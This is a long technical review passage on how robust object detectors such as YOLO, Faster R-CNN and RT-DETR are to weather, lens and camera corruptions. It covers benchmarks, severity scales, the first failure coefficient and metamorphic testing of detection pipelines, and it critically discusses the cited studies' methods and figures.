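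The benchmark also showed differences between detectors that scored almost the same on clean images. All five sizes of YOLOv8 had a clean mAP@50 of 99.2% or 99.3%, but under corruption the smallest kept 79.1% of that score and the largest kept 85.4%. The largest is slower, processing 56 images per second compared with 153 for the smallest on the same hardware. Larger size helped YOLOv8 most in snow, frost, fog and low contrast, and less in Gaussian and shot noise.

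Single-effect tests predict some pairs better than others. If two effects acted independently, the shares of performance kept would roughly multiply. For YOLOv8l, rain at 90.1% and fog at 97.7% predict 88.0%, close to the measured 87.5%. For the smallest YOLOv8, drops at 98.3% and low contrast at 57.0% predict 56.0%, but it kept only 40.5%. Drops alone lowered the share by only 1.7 points, so testing them alone would have missed most of the harm they do at low contrast.

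### Benchmarks of other recent detectors

A detector's weak scenarios can change with its training data. Wang and colleagues trained YOLOv8 on two further collections, SMD and SSAVE. The smallest version kept 90.2% in fog on SMD and 78.1% on SSAVE, which they attribute to the real images with fog, defocus and motion blur in SMD. In *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026), changes in brightness were among the hardest distortions for detectors trained on a small collection of tool photographs and among the easiest for detectors trained on COCO. The paper attributes this to COCO's greater size and variety. A claim such as "YOLO is sensitive to brightness" should therefore name the training set. The 2019 rule that corruptions must be new to the detector is also hard to enforce, since ordinary photographs may already contain them.

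Later detectors still lose accuracy on corrupted images, as earlier ones were found to in 2019. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR on corrupted COCO images, and the mAP of all four fell steadily as severity rose.

Evidence is mixed on which type of network is more robust, and knowing that a detector is a transformer is evidently not enough to predict how well it will do. Mahin and Das (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained several types on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and at night. DETR, an older transformer than RT-DETR, scored lowest on their robustness index, while the YOLO detectors' confidence scores best matched how often they were right. On surveillance images in *OD-VIRAT* (2025), DETR performed better in snow, and YOLOX and RetinaNet performed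 better under motion blur, but this is weak evidence because the comparison relies on inspecting example images at level 3. In Wang and colleagues' test, the largest RT-DETR did about as well as the large YOLOv8 models.

### Starting from the ways a camera can fail

The lists above grew out of effects that programmers knew how to imitate. Ceccarelli and Secci built theirs from the hardware instead. They used failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers go through a device part by part and write down how each part can fail, why, and with what result. From this they derived 130 altered versions of photographs from the KITTI driving collection and ran six detectors on them, counting a car as found at an IoU of at least 0.7. For the four detectors that use a single camera, these are some of the average precisions:

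| AP, % | Clean | Scratched lens, worst case | Dirty lens, worst case | Rain on lens, worst case | Rain on lens, best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastBox | 87 | 68 | 78 | 38 | 87 |
| SqueezeDet | 86 | 69 | 74 | 33 | 86 |
| SqueezeDet+ | 89 | 72 | 78 | 41 | 88 |
| ResNet50 | 88 | 60 | 78 | 21 | 87 |

The program simulates rain with five transparent pictures of drops, which it lays over the photograph. ResNet50 scored 21% with one picture and 87% with another, so its average of 67% reflects the choice of pictures more than the effect of rain. Ceccarelli and Secci used Automold to add flare, which lowered SqueezeDet+'s score from 89% to 57%. When they blurred the image over squares of 10 by 10 pixels, no detector scored above 60%, although a person could still make out the cars.

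Examining the hardware also revealed faults that a list of weather conditions would have missed. Lenses bend red and blue light by slightly different amounts, and the camera's processor normally removes the coloured fringes this causes. Without that correction, the four detectors scored between 23% and 56%, even in the milder of two versions. Other results need more caution. When one simulated processor fault doubled the width and height of the image, several detectors scored 0%, perhaps because of the image's size rather than its appearance.

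The other two detectors use a pair of cameras, and Ceccarelli and Secci altered the image from only one. These detectors stayed at 71% or more in two-dimensional detection with every rain picture. Altering one image is a fair test of a single cracked lens, but not of rain, which wets both lenses.

### How often a condition occurs

Failure analysis normally ends by ranking failures by risk, which combines how likely a failure is with how much harm it does. Ceccarelli and Secci left out this step because they lacked the data for credible ratings. Their experiments provided evidence of harm but not of likelihood, which benchmarks that apply corruptions at fixed levels cannot measure.

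A plain average over corruptions gives each one equal weight. Wang and colleagues applied all 25 corruptions to the SMD images, which come from the waters around Singapore. Three of the 25 are snow, frost, and frost with fog, so together they make up 12% of the score, even though a detector used there may never be exposed to them. A port authority with weather records could instead weight each condition by its share of operating hours. The result would still be an average of AP scores rather than a failure rate, but it would favour the detector that suits the port's conditions.

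The harm also depends on the driving situation. Ceccarelli and Secci ran a simulated self-driving car 2,700 times, with and without faulty images. On straight roads, some runs succeeded even when the image was completely black, because nothing was in the way.

### What a severity level stands for

Level 3 of one corruption can be much stronger than level 3 of another, even within one library. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how much each level changes the images of COCO. One of their measures, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, converts into a typical difference per pixel, on the scale from 0 to 255:

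| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 51 | 58 | 62 | 63 | 66 |
| Frost | 61 | 76 | 83 | 78 | 82 |
| Motion blur | 16 | 21 | 25 | 28 | 30 |
| Splashes on the lens | 3 | 15 | 19 | 28 | 36 |

By this measure, the weakest fog changes the image more than the strongest motion blur. Between levels 3 and 4, fog hardly increases and frost gets weaker. The first level of splashes barely changes the image. Operators with the same name can also differ. Becker and colleagues show two called "Gaussian blur", one from ImageNet-C and one from research on image quality, whose levels 1 to 5 do not match.

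Setting all corruptions to the same pixel difference would not make them equally hard. Michaelis and colleagues compared how much each corruption changed the pixels with the share of its score that Faster R-CNN kept. Unexpectedly, the detector did somewhat better on corruptions that changed the pixels more, though the correlation was weak (0.45). Fog and brightness shift nearly every pixel value but leave the edges of a car where they were, while noise breaks up fine detail. Becker and colleagues therefore use their measurements to describe the images, not to predict difficulty.

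A corruption level has no physical unit. The imagecorruptions library receives a photograph without distances, so no single visibility in metres describes the fog it adds. A level that left 40% of the contrast throughout the image would correspond to a visibility of 33 m for an object 10 m away and 164 m for one 50 m away. Testers therefore can't use such an image to check a requirement such as "must detect pedestrians at 100 m visibility". Hsiang and Chen (2023) avoid the problem in their preprint *Development of an Effective Corruption-Related Scenario-Based Testing Approach for Robustness Verification* by using a driving simulator, which provides every distance. Their mildest fog has a visibility of 164 to 200 m, and their mildest rain falls at 43 to 48 mm per hour.

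Arbitrary severity scales make comparisons between conditions unreliable. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* reports that its detector lost 95% of its mAP@50 in the heaviest fog. In an earlier study by Munir and colleagues, the same type of detector lost 50% in torrential rain and 77% in heavy motion blur, so the paper concludes that its fog does more harm than either. The heaviest fog has a β of 0.14, which means a visibility of about 21 m if the distances are in metres. If the heaviest fog had been set to a visibility of 50 m instead, the order might have been different. Comparing two detectors in the same fog avoids this problem because any error in the scale affects both.

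### Choosing corruptions that do not duplicate one another

The choice of corruptions can determine which detector scores highest. Three of Wang and colleagues' 25 corruptions include low contrast, once alone and twice as part of a fixed pair. Without those three, YOLOv8l would average 88.1% and RT-DETR-R50 85.0%, so YOLOv8l would have a clear lead instead of a tie.

Their detailed scores also show that some corruptions nearly duplicate each other. On SeaShips, each of the 13 detectors has scores for Gaussian noise and impulse noise that are within two points of each other, and its score for shot noise is a few points lower. Averaging over all the corruptions therefore counts nearly the same test three times. Every detector kept at least 98.9% of its score under elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression, so these corruptions raise all the averages but do little to distinguish the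 detectors. Becker and colleagues also point out that elastic distortion moves parts of the image but leaves the labelled boxes where they were. A detector can therefore lose points for correctly locating an object that has moved.

Hsiang and Chen propose a systematic way to remove duplicates, based on what a detector learns from each corruption. They train one copy of the detector on clean images and one further copy for each corruption. Two corruptions overlap if training on either also helps with the other. In an invented case, a detector keeps 60% of its clean score in rain after ordinary training, 80% after training on rain and 75% after training on fog. Fog training thus brings 15 of the 20 points that rain training brings, or 0.75. If rain training brings half of the possible gain in fog, the average of the two, 0.63, can serve as the overlap score. The selection then works as follows:

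1. The tester sets a threshold, for example 0.6.
2. For each corruption, a program counts how many others overlap with it by at least that much.
3. It keeps the corruption with the highest count and drops the ones that overlap with it. The average overlap decides ties.
4. It repeats this with the remaining corruptions until no pair reaches the threshold.

In their case study, fog represented rain, and one pattern of dead pixels represented four other pixel defects. Grouping the pixel defects is plausible because they differ mainly in the size of the dots. Fog and rain overlap partly because of how the rain was simulated. Streaks alone did not look like real rain, so Hsiang and Chen also reduced visibility, to 200 to 300 m in the mildest range, which means their simulated rain includes fog.

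For 15 corruptions, the method requires 16 trained detectors before the test begins, so it is worthwhile only if the shorter list is used in many later tests. The overlap may also differ for another type of detector.

Dropping a condition because training on another one helps with it is risky, since a detector without that training may be much weaker in one condition than in the other. RT-DETR-R50 kept 99.4% of its score in Wang and colleagues' fog but 75.5% in their rain, which has streaks but no added fog. Testing only in fog would have missed the weakness in rain. It is safer to test and report each condition separately and use overlap only to set the weights in the average, so that three kinds of noise count as one.

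## Raising the severity until the detector first fails

A benchmark with five fixed severity levels can show that a detector copes with fog at level 2 and does badly at level 3, but not where between the two its performance starts to drop, or how much that point varies between photographs. In a February 2026 study, Pettersen and Zhu set out to find the strongest weather in which a detector is still safe to use. They raise the severity on each photograph in small steps and record the point at which the detector's output first changes.

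### The first failure coefficient

The method treats a detector as a program M that returns one box and one class for an image. Let x be the seed image and φ(x, i) its mutant at severity i, from 0 to 1. The answers on the two images match if the classes are the same and the boxes overlap by more than a tolerance δ. The first failure coefficient is the lowest severity at which they don't match:

FFC(x) = min { i : M(φ(x, i)) does not match M(x) }

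The average over all test images is the detector's score for that condition. Pettersen and Zhu took the idea from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to fool a network. One measure of robustness in that research is the distance from an image to the nearest altered version that changes the network's answer. Pettersen and Zhu use severity as that distance.

They find the coefficient with a linear search:

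1. Run the detector on the seed image and save its answer.
2. Run it on the mutants at severities 0, 0.025, 0.05 and so on.
3. Stop at the first answer that doesn't match and record the severity, or record 1 if every answer matches.

Suppose a detector correctly labels a car in the clear photograph and in fog up to severity 0.45, but labels it a truck at 0.475. The coefficient is then 0.475, even if the detector would label it a car again at 0.5, because the search stops at the first failure. As with relative mAP, a detector that makes the same mistake at every severity gets a perfect score of 1.

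### Four detectors in seven conditions

The first experiment applied seven Automold operators to 100 photographs, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from COCO. Steps of 2.5% give 41 severities, so the test needs 100 × 7 × 41 = 28,700 images. Pettersen and Zhu report 57,400, twice as many, probably because their total includes the second experiment, which used another 100 photographs.

These are the average coefficients, with the standard deviation across photographs after the ± sign:

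| Condition | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | "Detectron2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.700 ± 0.184 | 0.611 ± 0.275 | 0.590 ± 0.261 | 0.542 ± 0.251 |
| Rain | 0.621 ± 0.204 | 0.402 ± 0.239 | 0.394 ± 0.259 | 0.404 ± 0.209 |
| Snow | 0.365 ± 0.178 | 0.151 ± 0.177 | 0.193 ± 0.233 | 0.125 ± 0.201 |
| Flare | 0.844 ± 0.136 | 0.527 ± 0.255 | 0.504 ± 0.293 | 0.545 ± 0.367 |
| Brightness | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.250 ± 0.287 | 0.240 ± 0.315 | 0.165 ± 0.278 |
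| Darkness | 0.988 ± 0.015 | 0.905 ± 0.242 | 0.886 ± 0.244 | 0.885 ± 0.275 |
| Shadow | 0.512 ± 0.038 | 0.195 ± 0.211 | 0.202 ± 0.253 | 0.104 ± 0.160 |
| Overall | 71.9% | 43.5% | 43.0% | 39.6% |

Faster R-CNN has the highest average in every condition. Brightness accounts for more than a third of its overall lead over YOLOv11s. The two YOLO versions are too close to rank. In fog they differ by 0.021, while each average has a standard error of about 0.027. Pettersen and Zhu suggest that extra training made the newer version less robust in snow and shadow, but those differences are also small enough to be due to chance.

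The last column is harder to interpret because Detectron2 is a platform, developed by Facebook AI Research, that implements several detection algorithms, including Faster R-CNN. *Detectron2 Model Zoo and Baselines*, the list of its ready-trained networks, includes Faster R-CNN with three kinds of backbone. Pettersen and Zhu don't specify which network they ran, so the best and worst detectors in the table may have the same architecture. If they do, the 32-point gap must come from something else, such as the training or the settings.

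The confidence threshold is one setting that could produce such a gap, but the study gives neither the thresholds nor δ. Suppose a detector's confidence in a car is 0.9 minus the severity. It loses the car just above severity 0.4 if the threshold is 0.5, but just above 0.85 if the threshold is 0.05. To avoid this problem, *AegisBench* fixes each threshold before the test, never adjusts it on corrupted images, and also reports mAP@50, which does not depend on a threshold.

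### An average is not a safe limit

Pettersen and Zhu conclude from the 0.70 in fog that one can expect Faster R-CNN to fail above 70% fog, and they call this limit "actionable safety information". But 0.70 is the middle of a wide range. If the coefficients followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.184, one in twenty photographs would fail before 0.40, one in six before 0.52 and half before 0.70, so a car that relied on the detector up to 0.70 would have had a failure in about half of its scenes by then.

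The real distribution may not be a bell curve. Whatever its shape, the one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at most a tenth of the values lie three or more standard deviations below the mean, so at most ten of the 100 photographs failed at or below 0.15. The published mean and standard deviation don't support a stronger guarantee at the 10% level.

In darkness, the averages could be even more misleading. If a detector failed on nine of 100 photographs at the first step, 0.025, and on the other 91 at 0.975, the average would be 0.89 and the standard deviation 0.27, close to the values in the Detectron2 column. A detector could therefore score nearly 0.9 and still fail on one photograph in eleven at the slightest darkening.

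Pettersen and Zhu recognise the problem and suggest combining the average with the standard deviation. Reporting the severity at which 5% of the photographs have failed would be more direct, although with 100 photographs this figure depends on only five of them. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) starts from the error rate instead. It studies a separate confidence threshold for each weather condition, with an upper bound on the expected share of missed objects, and states how many additional false alarms result.

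### How one unlucky pattern can set the score

Automold draws new random positions for its rain streaks, fog circles and flare each time it runs. Unless the tester fixes the random numbers, the mutants of one photograph differ in pattern as well as severity, and one badly placed streak can make the detector fail and end the search.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that heavier rain does no more harm than light rain, and that in every mutant there is a 2% chance that the streaks change the detector's answer. Over 40 steps, 55% of the photographs will then fail at least once, and the average coefficient will be

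0.025 × (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) / 0.02 = 0.69

The detector is equally reliable at every severity, even though this result looks like a limit at 69% rain. With a 5% chance of failure per mutant, the average severity at first failure falls to 0.44.

The result also depends on the step size. Pettersen and Zhu suggest that steps of 1% could make the measurement more accurate. In this example, 1% steps give each photograph 100 chances to fail instead of 40, which lowers the average from 0.69 to 0.43 with no change in the detector. Scores from random operators are therefore comparable only if the step size is the same.

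*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), the paper that introduced ImageNet-C, distinguishes average performance under general corruptions from worst-case performance under small changes designed to fool a particular network. The first failure coefficient falls between the two. Pettersen and Zhu's theoretical definition takes the minimum over every possible image of the condition, but their test tries only one pattern per severity. Trying more patterns could lower the coefficient but not raise it, and even light drizzle could probably make the detector fail if a streak fell in the wrong place.

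A better test would use perhaps 20 patterns at each severity and record how often the detector fails. It would also keep the streaks from each severity and add new ones at the next, as the boat benchmark described earlier does with drops.

### Binary search and monotonic failure

The linear search may need 40 mutants for a single photograph, while a binary search needs about six. The binary search starts at severity 0.5, continues in the upper half of the range if the answer matches and in the lower half if it doesn't, and keeps halving the range until only a single step is left.

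Binary search only works reliably if failures are *monotonic*, meaning that a detector that fails at one severity also fails at every higher one. Suppose an unlucky pattern causes a failure at 0.10, but the detector otherwise works until 0.80. The linear search returns 0.10. The binary search finds matches at 0.5 and 0.75 and a failure at 0.875, and ends at 0.80. Here 0.80 is the more useful answer, but only by luck. If the unlucky pattern had come up at 0.5, the binary search would have returned 0.5.

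Pettersen and Zhu write that it is unclear whether a detector that fails on an image at one severity also fails on it at every higher severity. The steady fall in mAP in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* doesn't show this, because mAP summarises many images. If the detector starts to fail on twelve photographs between two levels and recovers on seven, the average still gets worse.

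*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives a hint of such recoveries in models that answer questions about pictures. As corruption grew stronger, support for correct answers weakened, while some answers that had been wrong on the clean image appeared to improve. The paper interprets this as instability, not real correction. Detectors may behave differently.

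Testers can check for monotonic failure by counting how often the detector's answer switches between matching and not matching the seed as severity increases. A detector that fails monotonically switches at most once per photograph. This count is similar to the flip probability, which *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) describes as the share of neighbouring images in a sequence on which a network's prediction changes. Pettersen and Zhu plotted confidence over the whole range of severities, so they must have run the detectors beyond the first failure, and testers could count the switches in the same outputs.

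### What the confidence curves reveal about the operators

Pettersen and Zhu attribute the sudden drops in confidence described earlier to the rain and snow operators, because all four detectors show them at the same severities. The rain scores may partly reflect the same artefact. Three of the four averages are between 0.39 and 0.41, close to the drop at about 40% severity, and the fourth is 0.62, close to the drop at about 60%. This could be a coincidence, since the standard deviations of 0.20 to 0.26 show that many photographs failed at other severities. A histogram of the coefficients would show whether failures cluster at the two drops.

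For snow, the code in *weather aug utils* also suggests why confidence recovers after the drop at the first step. The threshold below which the operator multiplies lightness by 2.5 rises with severity, and the difference between pixels on either side of it shrinks:

| Severity | Threshold | Just below it, after the change | Just above it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 88 | 220 | 88 | 132 |
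| 0.5 | 149 | 255 | 149 | 106 |
| 1 | 213 | 255 | 213 | 42 |

At the first step, a dark grey road with small variations in lightness could break up into white and grey speckles. At higher severities the false edges weaken, although large parts of the image turn white. The average coefficients of 0.13 to 0.37 in snow may therefore reflect these edges more than anything that resembles snow. Albumentations offers the same method as "bleach" and describes it as fast but less realistic than its alternative.

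A drop in accuracy that only some models show is better evidence about the models than a drop they all show. In *COD10K-C* (2026), a benchmark for finding camouflaged objects, two of the tested models lost much of their accuracy between blur levels 3 and 4. The paper suggests that the texture features these two models depend on stop being useful at that point.

The reverse inference is less certain, because a drop in all models can also mean that the image no longer contains the objects. This probably explains the collapse at 90 to 95% darkness, where the image is almost black. Pettersen and Zhu conclude from the steady confidence up to that point that the detectors can work effectively at night, but darkened daytime photographs can't establish this. Mahin and Das found that the performance of their daytime-trained detectors fell by up to 62.9% in night scenes.

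Faster R-CNN's coefficients for shadow are also suspicious, because their standard deviation is only 0.038, about one and a half search steps. A hundred photographs of different roads and objects would be unlikely to all fail at nearly the same severity unless something in the operator changed there. Automold's shadow function takes a whole number of shadows from 1 to 10, so it has at most ten settings for the 41 severities, and Pettersen and Zhu don't explain how they converted severities into numbers of shadows.

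### Only the best-recognised object counts

The detectors in the experiment return many boxes, but the test keeps only the best-recognised object in each image. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that this may have caused errors and show a photograph in which Faster R-CNN puts several boxes on one car.

It might explain why the two YOLO detectors fail at 0.25 on average in the brightness results, even though confidence hardly changes over most of the brightness range. Suppose a photograph shows two cars, detected with confidences of 0.91 and 0.90, and a little extra brightness changes these to 0.90 and 0.91. The detector still finds both cars in the right places, but the box with the highest confidence is now on the other car. The test records a failure because this box doesn't overlap the old one.

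Keeping only the best-recognised object can also make a detector look better than it is, because that object is usually an easy one. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of detectors that accept class names as text, found them more robust on objects of at least 96 by 96 pixels than on those of 32 by 32 or less. They were also very robust when an image had fewer than three objects to find. A detector might keep finding a large car nearby until the coefficient reaches 0.70, but lose the pedestrian behind it at 0.10.

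Pettersen and Zhu propose extending the method to several objects. One way would be to give each box on the seed image its own coefficient, the lowest severity at which no box of the same class overlaps it enough to count as a match. A change in the boxes' confidence ranking would no longer count as a failure, and the tester could report small and large objects separately.

### The racing team's retrained detectors

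In the second experiment, Pettersen and Zhu applied the method to four YOLOv5s cone detectors from the Oxford Brookes racing team. The case study above describes the team's earlier retraining work. The baseline had no training on adverse weather. The second detector's training added synthetic images of seven adverse conditions and of orange cones, the third's added orange cones in synthetic weather, and the fourth's added natural images of adverse conditions. Pettersen and Zhu tested the detectors on 100 photographs of race tracks.

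The baseline's overall average was 83.9%, and the second detector had the highest, 89.6%. The third and fourth did slightly worse than the second but better than the baseline. The results by condition were uneven:

- **Brightness:** the baseline scored 86.7%, and the three retrained detectors never failed.
- **Flare:** the score rose from 65% to 92.5% with the second detector.
- **Rain and darkness:** the gains were between 2 and 5 points.
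- **Fog:** there was no clear pattern.
- **Shadow:** all four detectors had the highest possible score.
- **Snow:** the baseline scored 72.4%, and the best retrained detector 69.7%.

Flare and brightness account for all of the overall gain. Together they rose by about 41 points, which adds 5.8 points to an average over seven conditions, close to the actual gain of 5.7. The second detector's changes in the other five conditions must therefore roughly cancel out.

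Pettersen and Zhu suggest that the decline in snow could be a form of catastrophic forgetting. The decline is only 2.7 points on 100 photographs, and they give no standard deviations for this experiment. The detectors may also have had no synthetic snow to learn from. The seven conditions in the 2023 study included water on the lens and motion blur but neither snow nor shadow, and the team may have used the same seven here.

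The baseline's 83.9% is almost twice the 43.0% of YOLOv5s on road photographs, although the two have the same architecture and the baseline had no weather training. The coefficient evidently depends heavily on the choice of photographs and object classes, so coefficients from different test sets are not comparable. The high scores are also some evidence against the idea that the best box often jumps from one object to another. If these are the same photographs as in 2023, each shows about five cones, so the box would have many opportunities to jump.

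### From a severity to a limit in metres

A driver could not use even a reliable coefficient of 0.70 to decide when to switch off the automatic system. Pettersen and Zhu write that the severities first need to be calibrated against real measurements, such as visibility for fog and millimetres per hour for rain. This would be difficult for Automold's fog because the effect does not depend on distance.

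A test can avoid this problem by defining failure in physical terms from the start. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) measures whether a perception system reaches a required confidence before the car comes within its stopping distance of an object. In one experiment, the average confidence at the stopping distance of 25.55 m was about 0.70, below the required 0.75, so the system failed even though it still detected the object.

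## Tests that compare detections before and after the change, without labels

A racing team could check 700 mutants by hand, but a car maker may have millions of unlabelled frames. It can still run the detector on each frame and on a foggy version of it, then compare the two lists of boxes. Pettersen and Zhu compare only one object per image. To compare whole lists, a tester needs a rule for matching boxes and a tolerance for small differences.

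### Lost, new and reclassified objects

Let D(x) be the detections on the seed image x that reach the confidence threshold, and D(φ(x)) those on its mutant. A program can compare the two lists in three steps:

1. It pairs boxes of the same class with an IoU of at least τ, starting with the largest overlap and using each box once.
2. Among the boxes left over, it pairs those that overlap by at least τ but differ in class. These are the reclassified objects, and R is their number.
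3. It counts the remaining boxes on the seed image as lost (L) and the remaining boxes on the mutant as new (N).

The metamorphic relation is then

L ≤ a, N ≤ b and R ≤ c

where a, b and c are tolerances that the tester chooses. If all three are zero, the detector must return the same objects on both images, and only τ leaves room for boxes to shift.

In NRTK's haze tutorial, YOLOv11 reports a traffic light at some haze levels where a motorcycle stands next to a sign. The program counts one reclassified object if the new box covers most of the old motorcycle box, or one lost and one new object if it covers the sign instead. It also counts one lost and one new object when a box moves too far from its old position.

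### Consistent answers and correct answers

The relation compares the detector only with itself. In this invented example, 100 pedestrians appear in a set of seed images and again in the mutants:

| On the seed image | On the mutant | Relation | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| found | found | holds | 70 |
| found | missed | violated | 15 |
| missed | found | violated | 5 |
| missed | missed | holds | 10 |

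The detector misses the ten pedestrians in the last row both before and after the change, so they satisfy the relation. The five in the third row violate it even though the answer on the mutant is right, which can happen when an operator brightens a photograph and reveals someone standing in shadow. The detector misses 25 pedestrians on the mutants, and the test exposes 15 of these misses. Five of the 20 violations it reports are improvements. Without labels, a tester can't tell these improvements from cases where the detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there.

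Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, a framework for testing systems made of several networks, compared consistency with accuracy directly. They ran three image classifiers on corrupted photographs from CIFAR-10 and used the share of unchanged answers as an estimate of accuracy:

| Classifier | Estimated accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 84.94% | 83.09% |
| VGG16 | 81.74% | 79.84% |
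| Custom network | 81.33% | 80.00% |

The estimates are too high by 1.3 to 1.9 points. For a classifier, the error of such an estimate is

share of repeated wrong answers − share of answers that the change corrected

so the networks must have repeated slightly more mistakes than they corrected. The estimate works here because these networks are usually right on clean images. It was not precise enough to rank them, however. Chowdhury and D'Souza use it to pick out the custom network as the worst of the three, but VGG16 has the lowest actual accuracy, by 0.16 points.

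### From steering angles to traffic lights

Early tests of driving software checked steering rather than object detection. A steering network outputs a single angle, so testers can compare two outputs by checking whether their difference is within a tolerance. DeepTest selected combinations of rain, fog and geometric changes that activated parts of the network that earlier test images had not. Tian (2021), in *Detect and Repair Errors for DNN-based Software*, reports that DeepTest exposed thousands of erroneous behaviours in three of the best models from a Udacity self-driving challenge. DeepRoad (2018) generated weather images with a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images that another can't distinguish from real ones. Both results provide little evidence about detectors, since a car can stay in its lane in fog while its detector misses every pedestrian.

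Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TigAug*, tested detectors that find traffic lights and read their state. They applied 12 operators to two collections, LISA and Bosch, which together have about 46,600 images. Seven of the operators add rain, snow, fog, flare, overexposure, underexposure or motion blur, and the detections should stay the same. The other five recolour, move, add, rotate or shrink the lights, so the expected answer has to change with the image:

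D(φ(x)) = φ(D(x))

If the operator turns a red light green, the program changes "red" to "green" in the original detection before comparing it with the new one.

Lu and colleagues use mAP@50:95 as the criterion of equality. In their experiments, though, they compute it against human labels on both the seed images and the mutants. Their figures are therefore ordinary losses of accuracy, and the test needs labels in practice. They trained YOLOv5, YOLOX, Faster R-CNN and SSD on each collection, which gives eight detectors. On average, mAP fell by 39.8%:

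| Operators | Average fall in mAP | Largest fall in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, including flare | 42.6% | fog, 50.3% |
| Camera | 41.8% | motion blur, 63.5% |
| Traffic lights | 36.5% | rotation, 63.9% |

One fog setting lowered Faster R-CNN from 0.459 to 0.071 on LISA but YOLOX only from 0.220 to 0.207 on Bosch. The averages also include SSD on Bosch, which fell 35%, from 0.057 on clean images to 0.037 on the mutants, but a detector this weak would be unusable in any weather. Some of the loss may also come from boxes that moved by a few pixels, which can be enough to miss the higher IoU thresholds because traffic lights are small.

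The individual violations are more informative than the averages. Lu and colleagues show mutants in which a detector misses a traffic light, misreads its state or mistakes a car's rear lamp for one. These errors could have quite different consequences for a car, and a fall in mAP doesn't show which of them occurred.

### What people thought of the traffic-light images

Lu and colleagues also had graduate students sort the LISA mutants into natural and unnatural images, which took two person-months. On average, the students judged 27.9% of each operator's images unnatural. The share was below 10% for rain, both exposure changes, motion blur and shrinking, and between 32% and 56% for the other seven operators. In most of the unnatural fog and snow images, even people couldn't recognise the lights. Most of the unnatural flare images were night scenes with a sun-like glare.

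The large fall measured in fog is therefore partly due to many objects that no detector could be expected to find. When Lu and colleagues removed the unnatural images, the original detectors lost less accuracy. They conclude that the images can be used without manual cleaning, but their evidence supports this only for training. YOLOv5 detectors trained on unnatural images did about as well on natural ones as detectors that had not been trained on them.

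For the retraining, they added a fifth of each operator's training images to the original training set. The mAP on mutants rose by 67.5% on average, and accuracy on the original photographs hardly changed. A YOLOv5 trained on all 12 operators together reached 0.608 on the LISA mutants, nearly the 0.615 that the original detector scored on clean images. As with the racing car, the training and test mutants came from the same operators, so these results don't show how the detector would do in real fog.

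### Tracing faults through a chain of models

The railway system that Chowdhury and D'Souza tested has a YOLOv4-tiny detector and five classifiers. When the detector finds a speed sign, for example, it passes the sign to a classifier that reads the limit. A wrong limit could come from either network, so each has its own metamorphic relation. A classifier must give the same label on both images. The detector's relation has these conditions:

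- Every detection on the mutant must also be among those on the seed image.
- The two boxes must have an IoU above 0.9.
- The class must be the same.
- The mutant must not call any classifier that the seed image did not.

In the notation above, this allows no new or reclassified objects but any number of lost ones. A detector that returned nothing in fog would satisfy every condition. Allowing losses makes sense if the fog may have hidden an object, but for a train, a missed signal is probably the more dangerous error. The framework also compares which classifiers ran on the two images, which could reveal a lost speed sign, but the published algorithm counts this difference only if some network has already violated its relation.

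Chowdhury and D'Souza took railway photographs from the RailSem19 collection and altered them with imagecorruptions. For each network, they calculated how often it violated its relation in runs where the system as a whole failed, then divided by the sum over all networks. These are some of the resulting scores:

| | Impulse noise | Shot noise | Snow | Motion blur | Fog | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
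| Detector | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Speed-sign classifier | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Main-signal classifier | 0.013 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The paper names fog as the detector's weakness, although the detector's score is higher for brightness. The experiment included no other classifier, so by the paper's definition each column should add up to 1. The sums instead range from 0.10 to 1.05, which suggests that the numbers are closer to plain violation rates.

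The relation itself may explain the low scores for noise. If noise mainly makes the detector lose objects, it causes few violations, and the most harmful corruption could get the best score. The classifiers' scores benefit too, because signs that the detector misses never reach them. Chowdhury and D'Souza warn that the scores show correlation, not cause. The scores are useful for deciding which network to examine first, provided the tester also counts lost objects.

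### One score for unlike changes

Suh, Lee and colleagues, in *Metamorphic Test-Based Robustness Evaluation of Object Detection Models in Safety Critical Systems*, reduce the comparison to a single percentage. They trained three YOLOv5 detectors, for pedestrians, traffic lights and traffic signs, and altered each test image in 11 ways. For image i and alteration j, C(i, j) is 1 if the result matches the one on the original and 0 otherwise. With N images and M alterations, robustness is

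R = (1 / NM) × Σ C(i, j)

They drew 50 images at random, calculated R, and repeated this 100 times:

| Detector | mAP on ordinary images | Robustness | Most harmful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93.2% | 35.8% | rotation to the left |
| Traffic lights | 98.2% | 86.09% | snow |
| Traffic signs | 67.8% | 36.87% | darkness with noise |

The pedestrian detector is far more accurate than the sign detector on ordinary images but no more consistent, so accuracy on clean images evidently doesn't predict consistency well. The 35.8% covers all 11 alterations, and only rain, snow and flare are weather effects. Six of the others rotate or tilt the image, and the rotations go up to 175 degrees, which turns pedestrians almost upside down. The separate results for each alteration are more useful for assessing a particular condition such as snow.

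Suh and colleagues do not state how similar two results must be to count as a match. If every box in the image must remain after the change, crowded images will score worse. A detector that has a 95% chance of still finding each object, independently of the others, will find all of them in 95% of images with one object but in only 60% of images with ten. Pedestrians often appear in groups, which could explain part of the low score for pedestrians.

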